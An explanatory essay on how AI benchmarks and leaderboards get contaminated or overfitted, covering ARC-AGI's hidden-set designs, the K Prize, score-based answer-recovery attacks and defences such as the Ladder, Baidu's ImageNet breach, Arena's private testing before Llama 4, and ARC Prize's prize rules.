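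For version 2, the organisers stopped using the same hidden set for both the leaderboard and the final ranking. Every entry in 2025 ran on 240 hidden tasks. The leaderboard showed the score on the 120 semi-private tasks. The score on the 120 private tasks stayed secret until the contest closed and then decided the ranking. Entrants could still tune their programs to the semi-private tasks, but that would not win them the prize.

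The organisers also tried to make the three evaluation sets equally hard. They tested candidate tasks on 407 people, measured the share who solved each one, and divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. They removed the tasks that brute-force programs had solved in 2020. They also looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve, so that the final tasks would not overlap. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, a system that has not overfitted should therefore have scores within one percentage point of each other on all three sets.

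That can only be true on average. If a system solves half of such tasks in the long run, its scores on two random samples of 120 will differ by more than 13 points about one time in twenty. Like FrontierMath's holdout, matched sets can therefore reveal only large unfair advantages. The sets also differed in age, because new tasks went mainly into the hidden sets and tasks that had already been public stayed public. This was sensible, since nobody can make a published task secret again, but it gave models more time to encounter the public ones.

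Results from Poetiq, a company that builds puzzle-solving software around commercial models, suggest that the matching helped. Poetiq observed that many models did significantly worse on version 1's semi-private tasks than on the public ones, and described the version 2 sets as more tightly calibrated, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In November 2025 Poetiq said its systems had passed 60% on version 2's public tasks. ARC Prize then measured 54% on hidden tasks for a system Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro, a drop that could be due to chance.

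### Why secrecy was not enough

Making the hidden and public tasks similar in distribution had the side effect of letting developers produce more tasks like the hidden ones without seeing any of them. Version 2 had 1,120 public tasks to imitate, roughly ten for each private one.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a training loop in which a model trains on puzzles it has generated. The hard step in this kind of training is usually checking the answers, because a model that trains on its own mistakes gets worse. Answers to grid puzzles are easy to check. A correct rule must turn the first grid of every example pair into the second, so a program can reject most wrong rules without human help.

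A simplified calculation shows why the number of look-alikes matters. Suppose the hidden puzzles use K equally common kinds of rule, and a model can solve any kind it has practised once. After it has trained on N puzzles from the same distribution, the expected share of hidden puzzles that are still of an unfamiliar kind is

(1 − 1/K)^N ≈ e^(−N/K)

If there are 10,000 kinds of puzzle, training on all 1,120 public tasks leaves 89% of the hidden puzzles unfamiliar, while training on 50,000 look-alikes leaves less than 1% unfamiliar. Generating 50,000 is plausible, since researchers had already released a collection of 400,000 ARC-like puzzles by 2024. Actual coverage would grow more slowly, however, because real puzzles do not fall into neat kinds and model-written puzzles are probably less varied than human-written ones.

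Progress in AI makes this kind of preparation more effective. As Chollet and colleagues point out, reasoning models can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from what they already know. One practice puzzle then prepares a model for several related kinds, which has the same effect as a smaller K. The resulting score is also hard to interpret, because the ability to adapt in this way is part of what ARC-AGI is supposed to measure.

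Training on look-alike puzzles does not replace a capable model. NVIDIA's winning entry trained on synthetic puzzles and scored 24% in 2025, while Anthropic's general-purpose Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on hidden tasks that year. The comparison is uneven, because NVIDIA's entry used a small model and cost $0.20 per task, while Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 and may also have been trained on similar puzzles. Still, if such training were all that mattered, the specialised entry should have scored higher.

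### How much the Gemini 3 trace proves

ARC Prize (2025) said in its review of the 2025 contest that it believed this kind of overfitting was already happening on versions 1 and 2. Its main published evidence is a fragment of Gemini 3's reasoning that uses ARC's colour code, which the model had not been told. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers but wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

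The model had almost certainly learned this colour code from ARC material. A model that matched ten colours to ten numbers at random would get both of these right one time in 90, and the usual colour code for computer terminals is different, with 3 as yellow and 6 as cyan.

But a model trained on a large part of the web could have picked up the code without synthetic puzzles, even if nobody at Google had thought about ARC. The 800 public tasks of version 1 had been online for years, along with papers about them and hundreds of programs that contest entrants had shared. The trace is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data, but weak evidence that Google ran a training loop on look-alike puzzles and no evidence that hidden tasks had leaked.

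It also doesn't show how much the exposure helped, since knowing that 3 means green is not enough to solve a puzzle. A better test would give the model the same hidden puzzles with the numbers assigned to different colors. If its score fell sharply, it must have relied on familiarity with ARC's format. But the model might still have benefited from practice on similar rules even if its score held up, so this test could not rule out that exposure helped.

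### Version 3: hidden games unlike the public ones

The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that benchmark builders who want to test generalisation must make their hidden tasks unlike anything they publish. It chose the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 to be clear, fun and relatively easy. The 110 hidden games are harder and use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public games. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had nearly five public tasks for every hidden task across its two hidden sets. The foundation treats the public games purely as a demonstration and leaves scores on them off its official leaderboard.

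In the calculation above, this means that a developer who only imitates the public tasks cannot cover some kinds of hidden task. If half of the hidden games are of those kinds, the unfamiliar share will stay at 50% or more, however many imitations the developer makes.

However, a developer with enough computing power could generate training games that go beyond imitations of the public ones. All ARC-AGI-3 games use a 64-by-64 grid, 16 colours, a handful of actions and simple ideas about objects, geometry and physics. Games generated across that whole range would cover some of the hidden mechanics by accident. Training on look-alike games therefore takes more computing power under the new split, but it is still possible.

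Entrants still made quick progress. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, an AI start-up, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. This is better evidence of adapting to unfamiliar tasks than the same score on ARC-AGI-2 would be, because practice on copies of the public games should have helped less.

Leaks are harder to detect when the public and hidden sets differ in difficulty. If two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public one has probably been trained on it. In version 3, a system that hasn't been trained on the public games should also do better on them, because they are easier. A benchmark builder could partly restore this check by publishing a random sample of the hidden games after a year or so. If models trained after that date did better on the published games than on the ones still hidden, while older models did equally well on both, the newer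 models had probably been trained on the published games. This would use up some of the hidden games, but they lose value with age anyway.

### Collecting the test after entries close

Another way to prevent leaks is to create the test only after the entrants have finished. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, set up the K Prize this way in December 2024. It is based on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real issues that users have reported in software projects on GitHub.

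SWE-bench publishes its tasks, so developers can train on them. Keeping the tasks secret would not have solved the problem because, as Konwinski (2024) pointed out in *Konwinski Prize*, the issues and their solutions come from public projects that most models have in their training data. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called this widely used subset, which OpenAI itself had released, "increasingly contaminated".

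Konwinski promised $1 million for the first open-source system to solve more than 90% of the K Prize's issues. Entrants could use only open-source code and models with openly available weights, and Kaggle ran their programs offline with limited computing power. According to *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025), the first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams, and the organisers began to collect the test only after that. They used issues reported after the deadline, so no entrant could have trained on them.

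The winner, an engineer from Brazil working alone, fixed 9 of 120 issues (7.5%) and received $50,000. ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* contrasts this score with the top scores at the time, which were 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 34% on the full SWE-bench.

Contamination may explain part of that gap, but the two tests differed in other ways. The K Prize excluded the strongest models, and TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* quotes Konwinski as saying the scores would have been different "if the big labs had entered with their biggest models". SWE-bench Verified contains only issues that software developers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests, and freshly collected issues may be vaguer or harder. To isolate the effect of contamination, the organisers would have to run the same programs on old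 and new issues of similar difficulty. The K Prize score is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 14%.

Collecting the test late also delays the result. Konwinski had planned to announce winners on 11 June 2025 but did so in late July, more than four months after entries closed. By then many entrants could have built something better. Konwinski said in March 2025 that work on the next phase had begun, but no results from a later round appear to have been published.

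The method works best where people produce suitable tasks anyway. GitHub users report new issues every day, whereas somebody has to invent each new ARC puzzle and test it on people. The method also requires entrants to hand over a frozen system. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could promise not to change it after the deadline, but the organisers could not verify this.

### Expense, small samples and errors that outsiders cannot see

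New tasks are expensive when experts have to write them and mark the answers. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, uses a new batch of problems in each round. For its third round, in October 2026, thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. The best system solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Each solved two more than in the previous round, but the improvement could be luck on such a small test, or the new problems might have been easier. A fixed test avoids these changes in difficulty, which is one reason to reuse it despite the risk.

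ARC puzzles are cheaper to mark, but the organisers still have to find out whether people can solve them. For version 2 they held 515 individual test sessions, paying each participant $115 to $150 plus $5 for every solved task. That comes to between $60,000 and $120,000, before the cost of staff or of writing the puzzles. For version 3 they tested 414 candidate games on people and ended up with 135 in the three sets.

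Hidden tasks are expensive, so organisers have a limited supply, and splitting it into a leaderboard set and a final set makes each score less precise. For a system that solves half the tasks, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 3.2 points on one set of 240 tasks and 4.6 points on each of two sets of 120. The ARC-AGI-2 organisers accepted a less precise final score to get one that entrants could not tune to. That was probably the right choice, because with hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake, entrants had a strong incentive to tune.

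Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. FutureHouse could audit the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5% to 10% of that benchmark's tasks contain errors, even though three developers reviewed each one. Nobody can make an independent estimate for ARC's private sets without the organisers' permission. The organisers' tests on people are a good safeguard, but the testers ignored small errors in the example grids of a handful of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The organisers later corrected these errors.

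First Proof solves this problem by publishing everything once a round is over, including the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referee reports and the system logs. It can do this because it won't reuse the problems. A builder that wants to keep using its hidden set could let independent reviewers inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, or publish a random sample. If outsiders found no errors in 30 randomly chosen tasks, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of the remaining tasks were faulty.

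Secrecy also hurts entrants. A team working on ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 easy games to practise on, so it cannot measure its progress well without submitting. This gives it more reason to submit often and learn what it can from the leaderboard.

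## Limiting what the leaderboard gives away

Adaptive overfitting is possible because every score is a clue to the hidden answers. If a team changes one answer and its score goes up, the new answer must be right. A team that submits hundreds of times can combine many such clues.

### Working out the answers from the scores

Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions, and entrants submit a sheet of answers and see what share they got right. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

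1. Fill in k answer sheets by tossing a coin for each question, and submit them all.
2. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that they would now score above it.
3. Answer each question the way most of the sheets now answer it.

A coin-toss sheet typically misses 50% by about 0.4/√n, so after step 2 the average sheet is right slightly more than half the time. With 1,000 questions, it is right 51.3% of the time. The vote in step 3 adds up these small advantages. On a typical question, the right answer leads by about 0.8k/√n votes, while chance moves the lead by about √k votes. The expected score of the final sheet is therefore about

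Φ(0.8√(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With 1,000 questions and 500 submissions, this comes to 71%. On new questions the entrant would still score 50%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. This wastes half of the submissions, so 500 would give a score of about 66%. Blum and Hardt proved that the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), even if the organisers round scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is about three percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, far too fine to stop the attack.

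The attack depends on guesses that are often right by luck. Colouring a grid at random won't solve an ARC puzzle, so random entries would all score zero and reveal nothing. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) found that a test is harder to overfit when each question has more possible answers.

But an entrant with two decent programs can turn the puzzles back into yes-or-no questions. Suppose that exactly one of the two programs is right on 40 of 120 hidden puzzles, and that each is right on half of these. The entrant submits 40 random mixtures of the two programs' answers and then takes the vote. By the formula above, the result is right on about 79% of the 40 puzzles instead of 50%, which raises the overall score by almost ten percentage points. The entrant does not need to see the puzzles, because the software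 can compute each random choice between the programs from the puzzle's contents and so repeat it whenever that puzzle comes up.

### Keeping the best of many tries

Most entrants never attempt anything like this. They just keep the best of many versions, like the team with twenty versions in the earlier example. If a program solves 24% of such tasks in the long run, the standard error of its score on 120 tasks is

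√(0.24 × 0.76 / 120) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

The best of 100 independent results is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The best of 100 equally good programs would therefore score about 34%.

This inflation grows much more slowly than the inflation from the voting attack. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an entrant who only guesses can expect these scores:

| Submissions | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
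|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 500 | 55% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

The gain from keeping the best version is usually smaller than in the example of 100 programs, because a team's versions share most of their code and tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the correlation between their results is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, where two versions get the same result on about 93% of the tasks, the best of 100 would score about 28% instead of 34%.

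Scoring the chosen program on new tasks removes the gain, because its luck was specific to the old ones. The program that scored 34% would on average fall back to 24%. This works only if the team must choose its program before seeing any scores on the new tasks. Luck will still inflate the overall winner's score. If 100 equally good teams each enter one independent program, the best final score will again be about 34%, even if no team games the benchmark.

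### Limits, thresholds and noise

The simplest defence is to limit how often a team may submit. In the table, cutting an attacker from 500 submissions to 10 lowers the inflated score from 71% to 53%. But a limit also slows honest teams, and it fails if one team can open many accounts.

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that reveals less information per submission. It shows a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. A team that submits random answer sheets soon has a best score that further random sheets rarely beat, so most of its submissions reveal almost nothing. The margin also limits how many times the displayed score can rise. With a margin of five points, it can rise at most about 20 times between 0% and 100%.

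Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. An attacker therefore gains very little from each extra submission, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. However, the guarantee is too weak to be useful for small tests. With 1,000 questions and 500 submissions, their bound guarantees with 95% probability only that the displayed score is within about 35 points of the true score. Reducing that to five points would take more than 300,000 questions.

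The Ladder did much better in experiments than the guarantee requires. In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance, while the ordinary leaderboard's scores became strongly inflated. In a replay of 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant, so it would have harmed honest entrants little.

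Teams would lose more feedback on a small test. In these experiments, the Ladder shows an improvement only if a new entry beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Suppose a new version of a program gets a different result on 7 of 120 tasks. If the program gains four tasks and loses three, the team sees no change. It has to gain five and lose two before the leaderboard shows an improvement. Extra accounts are a problem here too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

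*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents the reusable holdout, which uses random noise as well as a threshold. The organisers' software scores each entry on both the public training tasks and the hidden ones. If the two scores are close, it reports the training score, so the entrant learns nothing new about the hidden tasks. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it reports the hidden score with some noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The noise limits how much any single hidden task can influence what the entrant sees. In the worst case, scores on an ordinary leaderboard with n hidden tasks become unreliable after roughly n submissions. Adding noise can raise that number to roughly n².

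This method is a poor fit for ARC-AGI. It requires public and hidden tasks of the same kind and difficulty, but ARC-AGI-3's public games are deliberately easier, so almost every honest entry would do worse on the hidden games and use up some of the budget. With only about a hundred tasks, noise strong enough to hide chance variation of four points would also hide most real differences between teams.

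The safest defence is to decide the winner on tasks for which no entrant has seen a score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends this after showing how contestants can exploit reported scores, and ARC Prize has done it since 2025. But it requires a closing date, so it does not help a permanent leaderboard that reports each new model as it comes out.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

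These attacks show the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined how much overfitting happens in practice, using 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scores each entry on one part of the test set during the contest and on another part at the end. If entrants had overfitted to the first part, their scores should have been lower on the second.

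The researchers found little sign of overfitting. They looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between the two scores was within two points, and it was about as likely to be positive as negative. Five had larger gaps, but one had not split its test data at random, and the other four had very small test sets or data from very few people. Among the top 10% of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was typically about one point or less. Some overfitting probably occurred, because the gaps in the most popular contests were larger than chance would produce and were clearer among the top entries than among teams' first submissions.

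Image recognition gives similar evidence. Researchers had tested models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures for years before Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both. Scores fell, but models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones.

There are several plausible explanations. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the √(1 − ρ) rule, that much similarity would cut the gain from keeping the best model by more than a third. Blum and Hardt suggest that many entrants look only at whether a new version clearly beats their old one, which has the same effect as using the Ladder. People may also forget or ignore most of their earlier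 scores, and ImageNet's 1,000 possible labels make random guessing almost useless. Mania and colleagues think several of these explanations apply together.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting submissions makes contests more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because Kaggle already limited how often teams could submit and chose winners using test data that didn't count towards the leaderboard scores. Entrants therefore had less opportunity to overfit to the leaderboard and little to gain from doing so. The results are good evidence that ordinary contests with these defences work, but weaker evidence that contests would work without them.

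The results also come mostly from large tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. If 100 independent programs each solve 24% of tasks on average, luck would raise the best score by about one percentage point on a test of that size, compared with ten points on a test of 120 tasks. ARC-AGI's hidden sets are far below the suggested minimum, so its organisers have more reason to worry about overfitting than most Kaggle hosts.

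### Baidu's extra accounts

ImageNet's organisers allowed each team two submissions a week to their test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48 submissions. The team submitted more than 40 times in five days in March.

Baidu had reported a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). Luck alone probably does not explain a lead of that size. With 100,000 test images, the best of 200 independent and equally good entries would gain only about 0.18 points from luck, and Baidu's entries were probably quite similar, which would make the gain smaller. But the team could also have used the scores to decide which ideas to develop, and the organisers mentioned this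 possibility. They said Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to enter for 12 months.

The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what the team called a mistake. Chen reports in *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* that Baidu then dismissed Wu. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) argues that checking a model four times too often to learn more about it is very different from deliberate gaming, and that the organisers' full record of submissions might show which of the two the team had done. The distinction matters less to other teams, because the extra scores gave Baidu's team an advantage either way.

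The organisers had a sensible limit but did not notice the breach for more than five months. A limit has to apply to the whole team or company, and somebody has to check for linked accounts while the contest is running.

### Private testing before Llama 4

LMArena, now called Arena, runs a leaderboard without hidden tasks. Visitors to its website type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

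θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

On Arena's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another should win by ten votes to one, and a model 50 points ahead should win about 57% of the votes. Visitors keep asking new questions, which should make the test hard to overfit, but a developer can still enter many versions of a model and publish only the best.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happened in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed records of about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they collected 5,800 of the site's head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard raised Meta's total to 43.

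Some of these identifications rest on only one or two answers, and a model can misstate its own origin. Meta's total was also unusually high because the study covered the weeks before a major launch. But *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Arena confirmed helping Meta with testing before the release. Arena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

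In early April, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled, because the model they could use seemed worse than some that ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". This was more serious than lucky selection, because more votes would not have corrected a score that belonged to a different model.

Singh and colleagues had a stake in the matter. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they started the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models less often than its commercial rivals. They disclosed this in the paper.

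### How much private testing was worth

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many variants and publishes the best one. With 20 variants of differing quality, the best score was about 50 points above the average, though a summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for ten variants. Arena replied that the effect was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the researchers chose the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily.

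Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the variants. If all of them are equally good, their scores differ only by chance. The standard error of an Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The approximation Singh and colleagues use gives a gain of about 18 points from picking the best of 50 identical variants. A more exact calculation gives 14 points, which is close to Arena's figure.

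If the variants really do differ, choosing the best one raises the score more, but most of the increase is genuine. Suppose the true strengths of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the best score will be about 47 points above the average. Only about four of those points will be luck, and the other 43 will reflect a real preference among Arena's voters. Arena is therefore right that private testing helps developers find their best model. But the comparison with rivals is unfair if some developers choose from 27 variants and others enter only one. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way. A variant that Arena's voters prefer may also be no better at anything else.

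The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. This does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores is exploiting such noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

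### Unequal access to the questions

Arena also gives developers its questions, which most leaderboards keep secret. A company that runs its own model receives every question visitors send to that model, and more private variants bring in more questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

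Arena objected that open models had a share of 40.9%, not the 8.8% it said the researchers had reported. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to almost 39%. The researchers also reported that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, against about 3% for the least-shown providers. These figures exaggerate the usual difference because they are each company's highest daily figures, from samples of only 100 to 200 comparisons. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

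Past questions are useful because some are asked again. Of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different amounts of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

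| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers concluded that the data improved performance on Arena-style questions without improving general ability. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test on which an AI model judges the answers, so the results are weak evidence about its live leaderboard. The gain on ArenaHard is too large to dismiss, but MMLU is a poor check on whether it carries over to other uses. Training on real users' questions could make a model more helpful in conversation generally without teaching it more facts. A set of conversations from another website would have been a better check.

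### What Arena changed

Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test several variants if there was capacity. It also promised clearer rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. A developer that publishes a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ, which addresses the problem with Maverick. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired.

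New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a score. If a model gained 14 points by luck over its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would halve that error in its combined score. Discarding the first 3,000 would remove it at once. The preliminary label is still helpful, but a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days, when the score is least reliable.

Arena has not adopted the two changes that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, which were publishing the score of every variant tested and strictly limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants, and Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developers. A company that can afford to build dozens of variants therefore learns more from the leaderboard than a small laboratory with one.

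## Setting the prize rules

A prize adds money to the publicity of a leaderboard, so the rules for awarding it determine which kinds of effort are worthwhile. ARC Prize changed its rules before each new contest and again during the 2026 contest. Chollet and colleagues reported the results for 2024 and 2025, and Faisal reported those for 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
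| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Prize for reaching a fixed score | $600,000 at 85% | $700,000 at 85% | $150,000 at 85% (ARC-AGI-2), $700,000 at 100% (ARC-AGI-3) |
| Prizes for rank | $50,000 | $50,000 | $275,000 (ARC-AGI-2), $75,000 (ARC-AGI-3) |
| Prizes for papers and write-ups | $75,000 | $75,000 | $725,000 |
| Mid-season awards | none | none | $75,000 (ARC-AGI-3) |
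| Winning score | 53.5% | 24.03% | 91.25% (ARC-AGI-2), 72.56% (ARC-AGI-3) |

In 2026 the total prize money doubled to $2 million and the number of entries rose more than sixfold. The larger prizes may have contributed to the increase, and so may better AI coding tools, which let more people build an entry. Teams averaged 10 to 12 entries each in all three years, so the growth came from more teams, and the typical team had no more chances than before to learn from the leaderboard.

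### Paying for rank or for a fixed score

A prize for rank always goes to someone, even if every entry is weak. In 2025 the fifth-placed team received $5,000 for a score of 6.53%. Such prizes reward small, dependable improvements, because solving one more puzzle can move a team up a place. They also reward luck, and more money depends on luck when the gaps between the top prizes are larger.

Under the first version of the 2026 rules, chance could have decided who won most of the prize money. In March, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $425,000 for first place and $50,000 for second. Near a score of 90%, the standard error on 120 puzzles is about 2.7 points, so two equally good programs can easily finish several puzzles apart, yet their prizes would have differed by $375,000. ARC Prize later switched to eight prizes that fall gradually from $75,000 to $15,000, which cut the difference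 between first and second to $25,000. The new rules were better, but changing them during the season was hard on teams that had already invested in winning the larger prize.

Paying many winners can encourage teams to register more than once. A team with two strong programs could enter as two teams and take first and second place. Under the final rules it would get $125,000 instead of $75,000, a gain of 67%, compared with 12% under the March rules. Organisers who pay many places therefore have more reason to look for linked accounts.

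A prize for reaching a fixed score pays nothing for partial progress, so it rewards ambitious methods over small refinements. It also costs the organisers nothing until somebody succeeds. But luck matters close to the threshold. If the threshold is 85%, a program that solves 82% of puzzles in the long run has about a 23% chance of reaching it on a set of 120. If ten such programs enter independently, the chance that at least one wins the prize is over 90%.

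Organisers also have to decide what happens if several teams reach the threshold. In 2024 the whole $600,000 would have gone to the first team, which turns the contest into a race and discourages teams from helping each other. In 2025, ARC Prize said it would divide the money among up to five successful teams. That removes the race, though each extra winner still reduces the others' share. Under the published rules for 2026, the $150,000 bonus was to go to the "first eligible solution", but Faisal reports that four teams shared it. ARC Prize awards prizes at its own discretion, and sharing was probably fairer than rewarding whoever submitted first, but entrants can plan better if the rules settle such cases in advance.

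Nobody claimed the $600,000 in 2024, which shows that nobody willing to publish their method solved the problem within the contest's limits. Chollet and colleagues went too far in calling this strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist. Their own report estimates that one existing approach could have reached 85% with a computing budget of several million dollars.

### What the $700,000 prize rewarded

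The 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, the interactive games, combined both kinds of prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible program to score 100%, and $40,000, $15,000, $10,000, $5,000 and $5,000 to the top five. A team's expected winnings, leaving out mid-season awards, were therefore

(sum over the five places of prize × chance of finishing there) + $700,000 × (chance of scoring 100%)

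Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and earned $40,000 for first place. It would have earned the same with 90%. A second-place team could have gained $25,000 by improving from 72% to 90%, and a team outside the top five could have gained $40,000, but only by overtaking others. Improving from 90% to 100% was worth $700,000 to any team.

A higher score might also be valuable because it brings a perfect score closer. To see how much closer, suppose a program either plays a game perfectly or fails it, and its results on the 55 private games are independent. If it has a chance q of playing each game perfectly, its chance of scoring 100% is q^55.

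| Chance of playing each game perfectly | Chance of scoring 100% | Expected share of the $700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1 in 70 million | 1 cent |
| 90% | 0.3% | $2,100 |
| 95% | 6% | $42,000 |
| 99% | 58% | $403,000 |

On these assumptions, going from 72% to 90% adds only about $2,100, while going from 95% to 99% adds about $360,000. Real programs tend to fail on the same hard games, which makes a perfect score somewhat more likely for a given average. But the grand prize would still reward reliability at the top and offer almost nothing to a team in the middle. A single faulty game could also make a score of 100% impossible, and entrants would then lose any chance at the grand prize.

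The prize encourages leading teams to gamble too. Suppose a team could enter either a safe program that is certain to finish first or an experimental one that will either score 100% or win nothing. The safe program earns $40,000 and a perfect score earns $740,000, so the experimental one earns more on average if its chance of success is above 5.4%. For a team that expects only fifth place, the break-even chance is 0.7%. These gambles are useful if the organisers want new ideas, but the final ranking may understate what the teams could have achieved. A team that may nominate two final entries can avoid the choice by nominating one of each.

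ARC Prize carries an unclaimed grand prize over to the next contest, so a team that scored 90% would have had a head start in 2027. But it would have had to publish its program to collect its 2026 prize, and its rivals could then have started from the same program. Organisers who want to reward progress between 72% and 90% could pay smaller amounts at 80%, 90% and 95%, though each extra threshold gives another group of teams a reason to keep submitting until they pass it by luck.

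### Requiring winners to publish their code

The open-code requirement changed the result of the 2024 contest. The team MindsAI led with 55.5% on the private puzzles, but chose not to publish its program and so could not win a prize. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%.

By keeping its method private, MindsAI gave up at most part of the $50,000 set aside for top scores, which is little for a team that thinks its method has commercial value. Chollet and colleagues knew of seven groups working on ARC-AGI with more than $1 million in funding each, and they acknowledged that small prizes would not persuade venture-funded companies to share their work. MindsAI had pioneered test-time training, in which a program trains its model further on the examples in each hidden puzzle before answering it. The public probably lost little in this case, because other teams knew of the idea and built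 their own versions. One of them, the ARChitects, scored within two points of MindsAI.

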